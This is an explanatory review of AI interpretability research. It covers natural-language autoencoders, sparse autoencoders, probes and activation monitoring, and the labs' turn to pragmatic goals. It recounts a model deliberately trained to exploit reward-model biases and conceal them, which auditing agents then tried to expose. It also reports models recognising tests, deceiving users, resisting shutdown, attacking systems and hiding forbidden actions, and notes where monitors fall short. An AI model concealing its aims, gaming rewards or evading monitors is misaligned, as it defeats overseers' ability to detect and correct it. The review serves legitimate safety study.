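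Whether the objection matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two versions of a test can pick the one with lower measured awareness, because a test that looks less artificial is better in any case. But a researcher needs evidence about the belief itself to claim that a model behaved well because it believed someone was watching.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to the much simpler method of asking the model whether the conversation was a test. If asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and work out something it had not considered when it first responded, and a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also avoid both problems.

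### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs a description that can reveal something unexpected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

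The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about this model. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover not just the model's odd habits but that the model knew these habits exploited errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | How well search worked alone | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an autoencoder |
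|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not available | The agent could find the hidden aim | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | Well | No benefit | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Less well than with pretraining data only | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents did worse with more data because they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and searched there first. When they had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they soon searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The NLA was close to a distraction, since a text search is enough when the right documents are available.

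The NLA was most useful when the agent had no data to search. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the response, some of which included the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The NLA helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but it didn't help them find many more odd habits.

The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. An autoencoder can list only concepts that were useful enough in training to get a feature, and this one's training texts did not include the invented documents. In an earlier study of the same model, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one trained without them. This suggests that the successful autoencoder may have worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data.

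The NLA's training texts didn't include the documents either, but the comparison is not quite equal, because the NLA began as a copy of the model under audit and so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. It might have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights, without finding that connection in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out knowledge stored in the model. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use that knowledge wherever it comes from, but the result doesn't prove that the model's activations represented reward models when it wrote the recipe.

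The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack. They trained both tools on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the general idea. They had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules gave it too little. The audit shows that an NLA can reveal a hidden aim without access to the training data, but success may be less likely when the auditor doesn't know which layer to read.

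### Monitoring models in use

A monitor usually looks for something already specified, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. It has to be fast enough to run on every conversation. Because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, using one on every token of a conversation would take roughly 500 times as much computation as running the model.

A linear probe takes hardly any. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned vector $w$ and adds a constant:

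$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, computing the score takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running the model. But the probe gives only a number, and someone must first collect examples with and without the property it detects.

An alternative is to apply the probe to a small set $S$ of autoencoder features, with strengths $f_i$:

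$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b$$

Nanda and colleagues had expected a probe limited to a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs. A probe on the raw activation can pick up any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. For instance, if all the harmful examples come from one website, it may learn that site's formatting. The limited probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and a person can inspect which features it uses.

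The DeepMind team reported in 2025 that the prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge, and in the work on Sonnet 4.5 they were no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. One possible reason is that an autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained, and a probe on its features can't use that part.

The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that someone who already knows what to study should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. The hidden-objective audit qualifies the first point, because an autoencoder can reveal only concepts for which it has learned a feature.

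Monitoring activations is becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown depends on written reasoning, so it may work less well on newer models.

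### What the laboratories are aiming for

Both laboratories once hoped to decompose whole networks into understandable parts, and both have since turned to more immediate uses. DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues gave two main reasons:

- **Models had become more interesting to study.** They now recognised tests, cheated on tasks and sometimes deceived users, so researchers could work on real examples of behaviour that might be dangerous in future systems.
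- **Progress on complete explanations had been disappointing.** Autoencoders still left large errors, and networks often compensated when researchers removed a component. Modern systems also reason at length, use tools and choose their words partly at random, which makes the whole process much harder to trace than the prediction of one token.

The team also wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and it gives some weight to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) arriving within two to five. It therefore recommends testing ideas on "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems that resemble the real goal, such as extracting a hidden aim from a model deliberately trained to have one. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, and trying complicated ones only if those fail.

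The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or how much a given improvement mattered. It thinks some work on complete explanations should continue, but that researchers should also show that this work helps with practical tasks.

People who value understanding for its own sake objected to the announcement. A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

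The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers compare methods that look inside a model with methods that don't require the same extra work. They then keep the methods that win these comparisons, whether or not those methods explain anything. The post's example is the NLA, which is meant to monitor a model's thoughts. Its descriptions can include thoughts the model didn't have, and they can't be traced to specific parts of an activation.

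The complaint about explanation is fair, but the language-switching case shows that a method can be useful without explaining the model's behaviour. DeepMind's own favourite example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, also gives some support to research driven by curiosity. It began when Anthropic researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research.

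Anthropic's announcement came a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning has become less informative. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to find out what led to this behaviour and explain it to the public. The team's current work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

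The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now describes these processes at several levels of abstraction. This changes what counts as a good description, because an account of a model's suspicions or motives can be useful even if nobody has broken it down into features and connections.

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about whole networks. He believes that researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they misread the early evidence. One influential example seemed to show a network storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons and recovering it later. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example of a feature being stored and recovered this way. If networks are not tangled, researchers don't need a second network to untangle them.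 They can examine the neurons and connections directly, with AI agents running many experiments. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and calls his retrained image classifier the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

If he is right, this removes one of DeepMind's obstacles, the error that autoencoders leave behind, but not the others. A network made of readable neurons can still compensate for a missing part, and a record of every neuron during a long task with many tool calls would be far too long to read. It also remains a prediction that readable neurons would make the whole network readable.

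The DeepMind team proposes judging ambitious work by its practical results, which suggests a way to test this prediction. An agent could repeat the hidden-objective audit using descriptions of neurons instead of autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the audited model, so they don't depend on whether a second network's training texts mentioned reward models. The agent might find neurons that connect the chocolate to reward-model bias, or again find only the chocolate.
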